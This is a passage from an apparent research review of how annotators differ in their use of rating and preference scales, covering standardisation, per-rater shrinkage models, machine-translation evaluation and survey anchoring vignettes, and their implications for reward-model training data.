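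Carelessness accounts for some of these differences. Son and colleagues found that large differences often involved annotators who gave many responses the same score after a very short look, or who spent over 1,000 seconds on a single response. Some of the rest may come from annotators setting different thresholds for a 4 or a 5, or wanting different things from a good answer. Agreement was highest on the worst responses and fell steadily towards the best, even though everyone had an example of a 5.

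One way to look for an offset between two annotators would be to check whether the same one usually gives the higher score. Overall agreement rates can't show this, because they are the same whether one annotator is always a point more generous or the two take turns being the more generous one. The distinction matters for training because subtracting one of an annotator's ratings from another removes a constant offset but not erratic differences.

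People may also ignore some of the steps on a scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a dataset of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people judged for hate speech. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, nine of which had five possible answers. The dataset's creators found that people didn't use the five answers to the question about genocide as distinct, ordered steps, so they merged them into two. Merging answers to other questions also made the human ratings fit the statistical model better, and only the questions about sentiment and respect kept all five answers. If a developer treats every step as one point, some of those points carry almost no information.

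Close agreement also doesn't prove that a scale works. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same questions. The models agreed well about violence, scoring 0.758 where 1 is perfect agreement, yet the thresholds between the five answer options were not in a consistent order.

### Graded comparisons

All the studies so far used ratings. Graded comparisons have an advantage here because a threshold can't reverse a preference. If Ana marks response A "slightly better" and Ben marks it "significantly better", they may differ only in scale use. If Ben instead prefers response B, either they want different things or one of them has made a mistake.

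In MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, many disagreements are about which response is better. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. Jha calls this figure a floor because such pairs tend to be easier. MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within each group did not vary. The experts' disagreements show that this is false, but they are not evidence that the experts use the strong label differently.

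*Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of MultiPref pairs as diverging preferences, meaning that annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a strong preference. The figure therefore depends partly on how annotators use the scale. A pair counts if one annotator marks A "significantly better" and the others mark B "slightly better", but it wouldn't count if the first annotator had the same preference and a higher threshold for "significantly better".

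For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Annotators could express a strong or a weak preference. On some pairs, their answers spread almost evenly over all the options, so they differed both in which response they preferred and in how strongly they said they preferred it. The paper analyses this disagreement pair by pair, so it doesn't show whether the same people keep choosing the strong label.

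A more useful statistic would be how often each annotator chooses the strong label, compared with other people who judged the same pairs. MultiPref has the data to calculate this. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) follows 80 MultiPref annotators individually, but it reduces their overall preferences to a direction or a tie before the analysis. HelpSteer2's published scores can't provide this statistic because, as Jha notes, they are averages with no annotator identities.

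The calculation would be precise enough to find large differences between annotators. The average MultiPref annotator gave about 184 labels, enough to measure a 40% rate of strong labels to within about 7 percentage points either way. Comparing an annotator's labels with the other three annotators' labels for the same pairs would show whether that person had simply judged pairs with larger differences in quality. If the rate was still high after this check, it would show that annotators' labels differ, but the cause could be a low threshold for using the strong label, strong preferences or noisy judgement.

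### Response styles in surveys

Survey researchers call these habits response styles. People with an extreme response style favour the ends of a scale whatever the question, and people with a midpoint style favour the middle. Researchers usually identify a style by counting how often someone gives such answers across many unrelated questions, assuming that few people feel strongly about everything.

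In a 1995 study, the psychologists Chen, Lee and Stevenson compared how teenagers in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered the same questions on seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than the other three groups. These differences were generally small and did not change how the countries compared in their average answers.

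Language also affects how people use a scale. In a 2006 study of students in 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that people who answered in English gave more middle responses, while those who answered in their own language gave more extreme ones. Answering in English probably doesn't weaken people's opinions, so this is better evidence of a difference in scale use than a difference between two countries, whose people may really feel differently.

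These findings come from ratings of statements and may not fully carry over to graded comparisons. If they do, annotators with an extreme response style would choose "significantly better" for weaker preferences than other annotators would. If they rated each response separately, the same style would widen the gaps between their ratings, and subtracting one rating from another wouldn't correct for this.

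Counting extreme answers also can't distinguish someone with this style from someone who feels more strongly about everything. This ambiguity is the free multiplier again, and asking more questions doesn't remove it.

### Labels that depend on earlier items

The same person may also use a scale differently from one hour to the next. In experiments by the psychologist Allen Parducci, context changed people's ratings. They rated the same square as larger when most of the other squares they saw were small.

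Kharyal and colleagues allowed for this in their robot study. Participants who had already given a clip the lowest rating could add a lower class if they later saw a worse one. On a fixed scale they would have had to put both clips in the bottom class or change what the other classes meant. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to response shift, health researchers' term for changes in people's internal standards over time.

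Statistical models of rating often leave such changes out. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), which deals with graders and other human raters, points out that in the usual models a rater's severity does not depend on the order of the items. It suggests that raters may also have an anchoring tendency, judging later items by reference to earlier ones.

For preference labels, this could be a problem even within one annotator's data. Meta's annotators used "significantly better" less often as the Llama 2 models improved, possibly because the two responses were becoming more alike. But if annotators also adjusted to the smaller differences, they might have labeled a pair "slightly better" in the first batch and "better" in the last. The true differences would then have shrunk faster than the labels indicate, and a margin of 2 would represent a smaller difference in later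 batches than in earlier ones. To test this, a developer could mix some early pairs into later batches and see whether the same annotators changed their labels.

### Do the labels predict what people do?

Defenders of response scales can point out that people's answers help predict what they do later. The answers would predict little if people used the numbers arbitrarily.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot responses and later judged 75 of the comparisons again. They preferred the same response the second time in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first chosen "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) where they had first chosen "slightly better". This would be expected if stronger labels reflect stronger preferences, but with so few cases, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The figures also pool different people,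 so they don't show whether one person's "much better" means the same as another's.

The best evidence comes from surveys of wellbeing. *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compared how people rated their feelings with what they did next, using about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. The lower the number someone gave, the more likely they were to leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, or to go to hospital. A single number for feelings predicted these events better than a combined set of economic and social variables. The relationship was also close to linear, so a one-point drop was associated with a similar rise in the chance of leaving at different parts of the scale.

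Oswald had earlier found that people's ratings of their own height rise almost linearly with measured height. Together, these findings are good evidence that people tend to space the numbers on a scale fairly evenly. The ratings of harm and hate speech are less encouraging, since some steps on those scales meant little. People may find it easier to use a scale evenly for their own lives, which they know well, than for a stranger's comment or an unfamiliar picture.

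Perfectly even spacing wouldn't be enough to put two people on a common scale, because one person's steps could still be three times as large as the other's. Their behaviour might not reveal the difference. Suppose Ben feels everything three times as strongly as Ana, including the misery of a bad job and the fear of leaving it. He will quit under the same conditions as she does. If he also needs three times as much misery before he lowers his answer by a point, their answers will predict their resignations equally well.

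Predictions can also be good across a whole population even when annotators differ greatly in stretch. Suppose half of all annotators spread their ratings three times as widely as the other half, regardless of what they prefer. If true preferences are centred on zero, the pooled rating differences will still have a correlation of 0.89 with the true differences in strength. Despite this high correlation, a developer who used those ratings as weights would give half the annotators three times as much influence as the rest for preferences of the same strength.

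## Can the labels be rescaled from the data alone?

A developer who finds that some annotators spread their ratings three times as widely as others could divide the wide ratings by three. This takes no new data, only a record of who gave which label. The simplest method, standardising, gives every annotator's scores the same average and spread. Range scaling instead rescales each person's scores to the same two endpoints. A more complex method, a hierarchical model, estimates an offset, a stretch or a set of thresholds for each person, and draws on the whole group's data where a person has given few labels.

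All of these methods make annotators' numbers look more alike, but whether they put preferences on a common scale depends on why the numbers differed.

### Equal spread and equal endpoints

To standardise someone's ratings, an analyst subtracts that person's average from each one and divides by that person's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

z = (rating − average) / standard deviation

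Suppose Finn rates three responses 48, 50 and 52, and Gita rates the same three 10, 50 and 90. Both average 50, and the standard deviation is 2 for Finn and 40 for Gita. Subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1. Range scaling subtracts each person's lowest rating and divides by the distance from lowest to highest, which turns both sets into 0, 0.5 and 1.

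Finn and Gita now look identical. In the simple model where a rating is an offset plus a stretch times a utility, at least two explanations with an offset of 50 fit their original ratings.

| Story | Finn's utilities | Finn's stretch | Gita's utilities | Gita's stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn compresses the scale | −1, 0, 1 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 40 |
| Finn hardly cares | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 20 | −2, 0, 2 | 20 |

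Standardising corrects Finn's ratings if Finn compresses the scale. But if Finn's preferences are weak, the raw ratings were already correct, and standardising magnifies those preferences twentyfold relative to Gita's.

More ratings wouldn't settle the matter. If a person's rating is a + b × utility, then the person's average rating is a + b × (average utility), and the standard deviation of the ratings is b × (standard deviation of utility). Putting these into the formula gives

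z = (utility − average utility) / standard deviation of utility

Standardising removes the offset a and the stretch b, as intended. But it also divides by the spread of the person's own utilities, so a standardised score is in units of how much that person's utilities typically vary. These units are the same for everybody only if everybody's utilities vary equally over the responses they rated. Range scaling instead divides by the difference in utility between the person's best and worst responses. It resembles the convention of giving everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and worst outcome a utility of 0, except that the endpoints are the best and worst responses the annotator happened to see.

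The choice matters when people disagree. Suppose Finn's order is the reverse of Gita's, so that he rates the responses 52, 50 and 48. The average raw ratings are 31, 50 and 69, and Gita's favourite wins easily. After standardising, all three responses tie. That may be a fair way to share influence, but Finn would get full weight whether he had strong preferences and used little of the scale or barely noticed a difference. Standardising doesn't work for someone who rates every response 50, because it would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero. The analyst has to drop that person or set all their scores to zero, which gives them no weight.

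Standardised scores also depend on what else the person rated. Suppose Finn rates a fourth, terrible response 10. His average falls to 40 and his standard deviation rises to about 20. His view of the first three responses hasn't changed, yet the gap between his 48 and his 52 shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 0.2. Under range scaling, the same gap shrinks from the whole range to less than a tenth of it.

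Range scaling is also weak because it sets each annotator's scale from only their highest and lowest ratings, which tend to be further apart the more responses they rate. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the average gap is about 2.3 standard deviations for five ratings and 4.5 for fifty. A one-point difference would therefore count about half as much from an annotator who rated fifty responses as from one with the same habits who rated five.

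*Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) suggests replacing the average with the median, and the standard deviation with the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A single terrible response then does less harm. This doesn't help the analyst tell Finn's two stories apart, because the distance between percentiles, like the standard deviation, grows with both the stretch and the strength of feeling. Standardising sums of money would have the same problem.

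In graded comparisons on a scale from −3 to +3, the preference changes direction at zero, so subtracting an annotator's average could turn a weak preference for one response into a preference for the other. The analyst would instead divide each label by the annotator's typical label size, ignoring direction. An annotator who always ticks "much better" and one who always ticks "slightly better" would then both have labels of size 1. This removes the extra weight an annotator gets from habitually using strong words, along with any extra weight from having stronger feelings.

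### Twenty thousand leagues of translations

Researchers who evaluate translation software have standardised each annotator's scores separately for more than a decade. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) had crowdworkers mark on a slider how fluently each translation read. The researchers then sorted the marks into two categories and measured agreement between workers on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among workers who passed a strict check for carelessness, standardising raised agreement from 0.34 to 0.48.

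Standardising raised agreement even more among all workers, only 13% of whom had passed the check, from 0.33 to 0.51. Graham and colleagues take this as a reason for caution. With four categories instead of two, standardising lowered agreement among all workers from 0.17 to 0.14.

WMT, the annual translation competition, made scores from 0 to 100 its main form of judgement in 2017 and standardised them by annotator. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) lists the assumptions behind this, the first being that each translation has an underlying quality about which annotators roughly agree. If so, two annotators who score the same translations, or large random samples of them, should see the same spread of quality, and standardising their scores gives a common scale. Developers can't assume this for questions like the loan, where annotators want different things and may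 care to different degrees. Assigning prompts at random would even out the material each person sees, but not how much each person cares about it.

The translations were not always comparable either. If one annotator averages 70 and another 60 on different sentences, the first may be more lenient or may have seen better translations. In Knowles's example, a score of 50 becomes 0 when an annotator's four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, 0.39 when they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 when they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. An annotator with fixed standards could give all three sets of scores if one batch included a bad translation and another included a perfect one.

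Until 2018, WMT's annotators scored isolated sentences, and nearly every batch included all the competing systems. In 2019 WMT began showing them several sentences from a document together, all translated by one system, and a batch could no longer cover every system. Knowles recalculated the rankings from 2018 to 2020 without certain scores. If standardising removed only differences between annotators, the order of the remaining systems should have stayed the same.

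| Scores removed | Rankings that changed, isolated sentences | Rankings that changed, sentences in context |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places, but some were larger. In the 2020 English–German ranking, Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations and left the other scores unchanged. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 put a system called AFRL significantly above one called PROMT_NMT, but dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly above AFRL. Part of the problem was that some of WMT's data identified only the batch, not the annotator, so WMT standardised each batch separately.

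The same error can occur with preference datasets. PRISM's participants scored answers to their own prompts, so the average and spread of each participant's scores partly reflect what that person asked. Standardising Meta's Llama 2 labels batch by batch would enlarge the small differences in the later batches until they matched the large differences in the early ones.

Even when annotators score identical material, standardising can't remove every difference in how they use the scale. Knowles and Lo studied about 100 translated sentences per language pair, all scored by every annotator for that pair. Among the English–Japanese annotators, one never went below 52, while most gave some scores under 25. Standardising can correct for that, but not for differences in the shape of the score distributions, because subtracting one number and dividing by another leaves the shape unchanged. Some annotators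 gave mostly very high or very low scores, and some spread theirs fairly evenly around a middle value. One treated the slider as a short list of options, placing 98 of 100 scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the interface had tick marks.

Another real annotator resembled Finn, giving 100 scores between 83 and 87, 51 of them exactly 85. The standard deviation is about 0.8 points, so standardising turns a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations, the same as a 32-point difference from a colleague whose standard deviation is 25 points. Yet one point on such a slider can be as little as six pixels. This annotator may have seen real differences and compressed them, found all the translations about equally good, or hardly moved the slider between clicks.

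Standardising also cannot make annotators agree. As long as all of an annotator's scores go through the same formula, their correlation with any other annotator does not change. For English–Japanese, the median rank correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.25, with a range of −0.10 to 0.69.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested whether standardising scores makes rankings more reliable. Professional translators marked errors as major or minor, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Raters who judged the same items produced different distributions of scores, apparently because some raters counted as major what others counted as minor. Riley and colleagues compared standardised scores with raw scores, with scores rescaled to give every rater the same average, and with a version of those rescaled scores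 that gave more weight to raters who had found more errors. Equalising the raters makes sense if they all deserve equal trust. The weighted version assumes that raters seldom invent errors but often miss them, so those who find more are doing better work. The ratings alone don't show which assumption is right.

They judged standardising by how often a repeat of the study would confirm every significant difference between systems. They recommend it only weakly, because it helped most in studies that didn't follow their other recommendations, such as having the same rater judge every system's version of a document. A competition needs a stable ranking, but stability is weaker evidence of a common scale, because a procedure can give some raters' preferences too much weight in the same way every time.

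The practice continues in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), which standardises error-based scores as Riley and colleagues did. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators now evaluate the systems at WMT, using a protocol called Error Span Annotation for most language pairs.

### Borrowing from the group

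An average and a spread calculated from three ratings mostly reflect chance. A hierarchical model deals with this by assuming that people's offsets, stretches or thresholds follow some distribution, and by pulling the estimate from each person's own data towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Suppose annotators tick "significantly better" 40% of the time on average, and the analyst gives that average as much weight as 20 labels. Hugo uses the strong label on nine of his first ten pairs. The estimate of his long-run rate is (9 + 0.4 × 20) / (10 + 20), or 57%, rather than 90%. If he uses it on 180 of his first 200 pairs, which is also 90%, the estimate is (180 + 8) / 220, or 85%. A real model would estimate the weight of the group average from how much annotators differ, giving it more weight when they are more alike.

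Hugo's threshold can be estimated from his rate of strong labels only by comparing that rate with something else. The simplest models give each response one true value that all annotators share. If other annotators used the strong label less often on the same pairs, Hugo must have a low threshold or a lot of noise, because the model assumes he feels no more strongly than they do. If the model gave Hugo his own utilities, the data would no longer determine his multiplier. The software would still produce an estimate, but it would come from the analyst's assumptions about how much thresholds and feelings vary across the group.

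Liu and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward, which is multiplied by a personal factor. Their algorithm alternates between the reward and the factors, improving each while holding the other fixed. But two annotators with the same recorded traits get the same factor, even if they use the labels very differently.

### PEBS: a personal map for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates an offset and a stretch for each individual and tests them on preference data. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and the ingredients are decades old. The method leaves the reward model alone and adds a personal map from its score to the person's rating:

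rating = α × reward + β + noise

Here β is the person's offset and α is the person's stretch, the number of rating points that go with one unit of reward. Raj first trained a reward model on the pooled preferences of PRISM's participants. Next, ordinary regression gave each person an α and a β of their own. The last step pulls both towards the group's values:

final α = ω × (own α) + (1 − ω) × (group α), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

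In this formula, τ² is the variance of the true stretches across people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate, which falls as the person gives more ratings. The offset's formula has the same form. On PRISM, τ² for the offset is about 116, which means offsets typically differ from the average by 11 points out of 100. The noise in single ratings has a standard deviation of 23.5, so V for the offset is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. With five ratings, ω is 0.51, and with 46, about the average in PRISM, it is 0.91. If a person's ratings run 20 points above the group's map, the method raises its predictions for that person by about 10 points after five ratings and 18 after 46.

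Raj fitted maps for 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each and tested how well the maps predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The test used root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss.

| Method | Error, in points out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One map for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate map for each person, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

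The improvement is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 7.6% to 9.4%, but it amounts to about two points, and the typical error is still 23 points. It is also smaller in stricter tests. The error fell by 7.55% when Raj fitted the maps on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, and by 5.88% when each test used a conversation left out of the fitting. On that last test, P-GenRM, a rival method that sorts users into learned types, reduced the error by 8.13%.

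The result also held on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The error fell by 9.66% on that dataset. PEBS improved predictions on both datasets across three reward models. The gain on OASST2, another public dataset, was only 1.21%.

With about three ratings per person, the method predicted worse than the single map shared by everyone, but with five it predicted better. Unshrunk personal maps needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared map. Raj advises using the group's map until a person has given five ratings.

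PEBS predicted the ratings of 1,002 participants better than the single map did, but it predicted those of the other 392 (28.1%) worse. Results varied most for people with few ratings, because shrinkage pulls them hardest towards the average, which is wrong for someone who really is unusual. If such people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, those groups will get more of the worse predictions. Raj recommends auditing minority raters where decisions depend on them.

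Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual records. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained people's offsets and stretches. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This counts against building personal factors from a few traits, as Liu and colleagues propose. It is also mildly reassuring about pooling, although habits and tastes could still be linked within those groups.

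The evidence for graded comparisons is discouraging. Raj derived a formula that forecasts the improvement from a short pilot, and on four rating datasets its forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement. On MultiPref, whose annotators compare responses on a five-point scale, it forecast an improvement of 17.96%, but the actual improvement was 0.47%. Raj attributes this to the method's assumption that differences between people are normally distributed, which five ordered options don't fit, and says such labels need a different model. Graded comparisons may also have less to correct, because a personal offset would be a habit of favouring whichever response comes first, which is probably rarer than a habit of giving high scores.

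### Most of the gain is in the offset

When Raj tested the two corrections separately on PRISM, correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the stretch reduced it by 0.74%. Most of the offset's benefit remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores at random, so it doesn't depend on the responses. Knowing that someone usually gives high ratings is enough to predict that their next rating will be high.

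For preference strength, correcting the offset is less useful than correcting the stretch, because a constant offset cancels out of rating differences. Only the stretch can change how large one person's preference looks compared with another's, and correcting it added about one percentage point to the improvement from the offset correction.

On PluriHarms, each correction made predictions worse when Raj used it alone, and only the two together helped. This may be because regression fits a person's offset and stretch together, so the offset fitted with an unusually steep line may be wrong for a line of average steepness.

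PEBS also can't improve a reward model's choice between two responses, because α × reward + β keeps them in the same order whenever α is positive. Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative α after shrinkage, and it was close to zero. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with both the single map and the personal ones.

The size of the gap can change, and so can any loss that depends on it. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, although the median change was near zero and a minority of users accounted for the gain. Raj describes these users as having unusual offsets. But both responses in a pair get the same offset, which cancels, so the gain must have come from the stretch.

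Raj reports two further benefits for training. In a reinforcement learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. Because the maps change the size of rewards but not their order, a developer might get some of this benefit by making training push less strongly towards high scores. Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new language models on them, which raised accuracy on pairs from unseen users by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if both responses in a pair go through one person's map, the corrected reward ranks them in the same order as the uncorrected one. Unless the relabelling also used the size of the gaps, this improvement came from the shared reward model.

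### What does the personal stretch measure?

Raj's α is the slope of a line through one person's ratings, plotted against a reward that the whole group's preferences produced. If the person's rating is a + b × utility, the slope is

α = b × (correlation between the person's utility and the shared reward) × (spread of the person's utility) / (spread of the shared reward)

Only b describes how the person uses the scale. The correlation measures how closely the person's tastes match the pooled ones, and the spread of utility measures how strongly the person feels. In the next table, the shared reward has a spread of 1, and three people have half the typical slope, each for a different reason.

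| Person | True stretch b | Correlation with shared reward | Spread of utility | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participant | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 12 |
| Compresses the scale | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Cares half as much | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 |
| Has unusual tastes | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 6 |

The reason makes no difference for predicting ratings. If the shared reward is a poor predictor of what someone likes, the best prediction is close to that person's average, and a small α is correct. But to build a common scale, a developer would have to invert the map by subtracting β from each rating and dividing by α. This would double the ratings of all three people relative to the typical participant's. That would correct the first person's ratings, but it would give the second and third people twice the weight they should have, the third only because they disagree with the majority. The multiplier, 1/α, grows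 without limit as the correlation approaches zero.

The slope also depends on the quality of the shared reward. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj ran PEBS on it by treating five criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. With some reward models the error on coherence fell by about 40%, but with two others it more than doubled. Those two models' predictions hardly varied, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Raj reports the link between low variation and higher error as an observed pattern, not a proven cause.

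Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM's slopes to differences in values between people, which outweigh rating noise by a factor of about 16. Elsewhere the paper treats the slopes and offsets as calibration, separate from reasonable disagreement about content. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If values produce most of the variation, dividing by α would mostly remove differences in what people want, but the aim was to remove differences in how they use the slider. The high ratio to noise also doesn't establish that values are responsible, because a lifelong habit of compressing the scale would be just as consistent.

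A larger improvement in prediction wouldn't resolve this, because both stories about Finn predict his ratings exactly but differ tenfold on how much he cares.

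## Can shared reference items or clearer instructions align the scales?

Finn may give ratings in a narrow range because he compresses the scale or because he hardly cares. His ratings alone can't show which, but an anchor item that every annotator rates might. If an item has the same true value for Finn and Gita, a persistent difference between their ratings of it must come from how they use the scale. Survey researchers have used anchors like this for more than twenty years, mostly to compare countries.

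### Invented people as anchors

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five invented people who lacked clean drinking water, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. In one, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. In another, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence". Jane, who falls between them, thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win.

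The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the vignettes. With Moses, Jane and Alison there are seven positions, from 1 (below Moses) to 7 (above Alison). Suppose one respondent reports "a lot of say" but gives Jane "unlimited say", and another reports "some say" but gives Jane "little say". The first ranks below Jane and the second above her, so the correction reverses the order of their original answers.

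The correction also reversed the order of the two countries. The 430 Chinese respondents had reported more say in government than the 551 Mexicans, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely declared free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. After the correction, the Mexicans ranked higher. 40% of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves below Moses. King's group also tried the method on eyesight, which an eye chart can measure. Slovakians did substantially better on the chart than Chinese participants but described their eyesight as worse. Correcting these descriptions with vignettes restored the chart's ranking.

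For numerical ratings, King and colleagues give a formula that uses two vignettes, whose true values the analyst sets at 0 and 1:

corrected answer = (own answer − rating of lower vignette) / (rating of higher vignette − rating of lower vignette)

The subtraction removes a person's offset and the division removes the stretch. This is range scaling with the same two endpoints for everyone.

The method relies on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives a vignette the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought a vignette was about influence through elections and others thought it was about personal connections. Response consistency means that people use the labels the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. It would fail if people who felt inferior to Alison applied a stricter standard for "a lot of say" to themselves than to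 her.

### When the anchors slip

The first assumption is harder to defend for vignettes about life satisfaction. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011), in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?*, studied 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. More than 90% of the Danes called themselves satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with just over 60% of the Italians. Respondents also rated the life satisfaction of two invented people. One was Carry, a 72-year-old widow who owns her house, plays bridge twice a week and has painful arthritis. Nearly 80% of the Danes thought Carry was satisfied or very satisfied, but fewer than 40% of the French did. After a correction for such differences, the Danes no longer led the Italians or the French, and the Netherlands ranked first.

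The correction assumes that Danes say "satisfied" more readily than the French. But the French may believe that a life like Carry's is less satisfying, in which case the correction removes a difference in what people think makes a good life. Angelini and colleagues note that the corrected ranking is closer to objective indicators such as the Human Development Index. This gives the correction some support, but the index measures income, education and life expectancy, so it can't show how satisfied a widow with arthritis should be.

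In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on English data about older people's mobility and cognitive functioning. If everyone perceives two vignettes alike, the perceived distance between them shouldn't vary with respondents' characteristics, but it did for both kinds of health. To test response consistency, the researchers estimated people's thresholds using objective health measures and compared them with the thresholds from the vignettes. A strict version of this test rejected response consistency for both kinds of health, while a weaker version did not reject it for cognitive functioning. If vignettes about something as concrete as mobility fail these tests, anchors about the quality of a chatbot's response could easily fail them too.

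Developers would also need to correct for differences between individuals, which is harder than correcting for differences between countries. King and colleagues' full statistical model predicts thresholds from recorded traits, so only a sample of respondents has to rate the vignettes. But it gives two people with the same recorded traits the same thresholds. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study from Qatar, observes that vignette research has mostly compared groups and neglected differences between people within each group.

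### Circles instead of stories

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured differences in how people use rating scales by asking "calibration questions", which should have the same true answer for everyone. Their online survey included nine vignettes and nine questions about pictures, such as how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was. Participants answered on the same 0 to 100 slider they used to rate their own lives. Of the 5,970 people who completed the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks and entered the main analysis.

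Apart from random error, one person's answers to the calibration questions were close to a straight-line function of another's, so an offset and a stretch were enough to describe how each person used the slider.

| | Offset | Stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across people | Standard deviation of 7.9 points | 95% of people between 0.4 and 1.6, where the average is 1 |
| Share of variation that demographics explain | 7% | 14% |
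| Share that persisted after about seven weeks | 55% | 89% |

Someone at the top of the 95% range spreads answers four times as widely as someone at the bottom. Scale use was related to age, income, employment, marriage and religion. For example, the more often people attended religious services, the higher their ratings were and the less they spread them. But most of the variation was between people with similar demographics, as in Raj's analysis of PRISM. The stretch matters more for preference strength and was also the more stable of the two.

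Correcting for scale use made little difference to how life satisfaction varied with income, marriage and other characteristics, but it changed several of the same relationships for anxiety. People's scales differed little near 70 on the slider, where average life satisfaction fell, and differed more near 55, the average for not feeling anxious. The correction also cut the estimated variance of wellbeing by more than half, although about four-fifths of that reduction came from removing random error.

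As a check, participants reported their height both on the slider and in feet and inches. A difference of one standard deviation in actual height corresponded to a difference of 0.49 standard deviations on the slider before the correction and 0.85 after it. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91. These are large improvements, but the correction also removes random error from the standard deviation, which would raise both figures even if everyone used the slider the same way.

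Pictures are appealing as anchors for preference data because nobody has a stake in how dark a circle is. An annotator who spreads their circle ratings widely must be doing so because of habit or eyesight, not strong feelings. However, people's ratings of the pictures were only weakly related to their ratings of their own lives, with a correlation of 0.12 for both the averages and the spreads. For the vignettes, the correlations were 0.39 for the averages and 0.46 for the spreads, but Benjamin and colleagues warn that respondents may fill in gaps in a story with details from their own lives, which would inflate the correlations.

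A perfect correction for how people rate circles would solve only part of the problem. Ana and Ben could rate every circle identically and still each reserve 100 for the strongest preference they ever feel, even if one person's strongest preference is weaker than the other's.

Benjamin and colleagues also advise against correcting individuals, because dividing by a noisy estimate of someone's stretch gives biased and erratic results. With 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretch was 0.27, nearly as large as the standard deviation of true stretch between people, about 0.3. An annotator whose true stretch is 1 might get an estimate of 0.73 or 1.27, and dividing by those would multiply the person's scores by 1.37 or 0.79. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as usual, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 130 questions. Benjamin and colleagues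 instead correct averages and correlations for the whole sample, but a developer can't use those corrections to find out whether Ana or Ben cares more.

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, had two wellbeing researchers evaluate the study. Their reviews, collected in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, are enthusiastic but raise practical concerns. Caspar Kaiser wanted more diverse and reliable samples, and comparisons with existing corrections. Alberto Prati doubted that the method would work as well with only the two or three calibration questions that most surveys would have room for. He suspected that the burden of extra questions is one reason vignettes haven't been used at scale. Extra questions are less of an obstacle in annotation, where one person may give hundreds or thousands of labels.

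### The anchor gap as a unit

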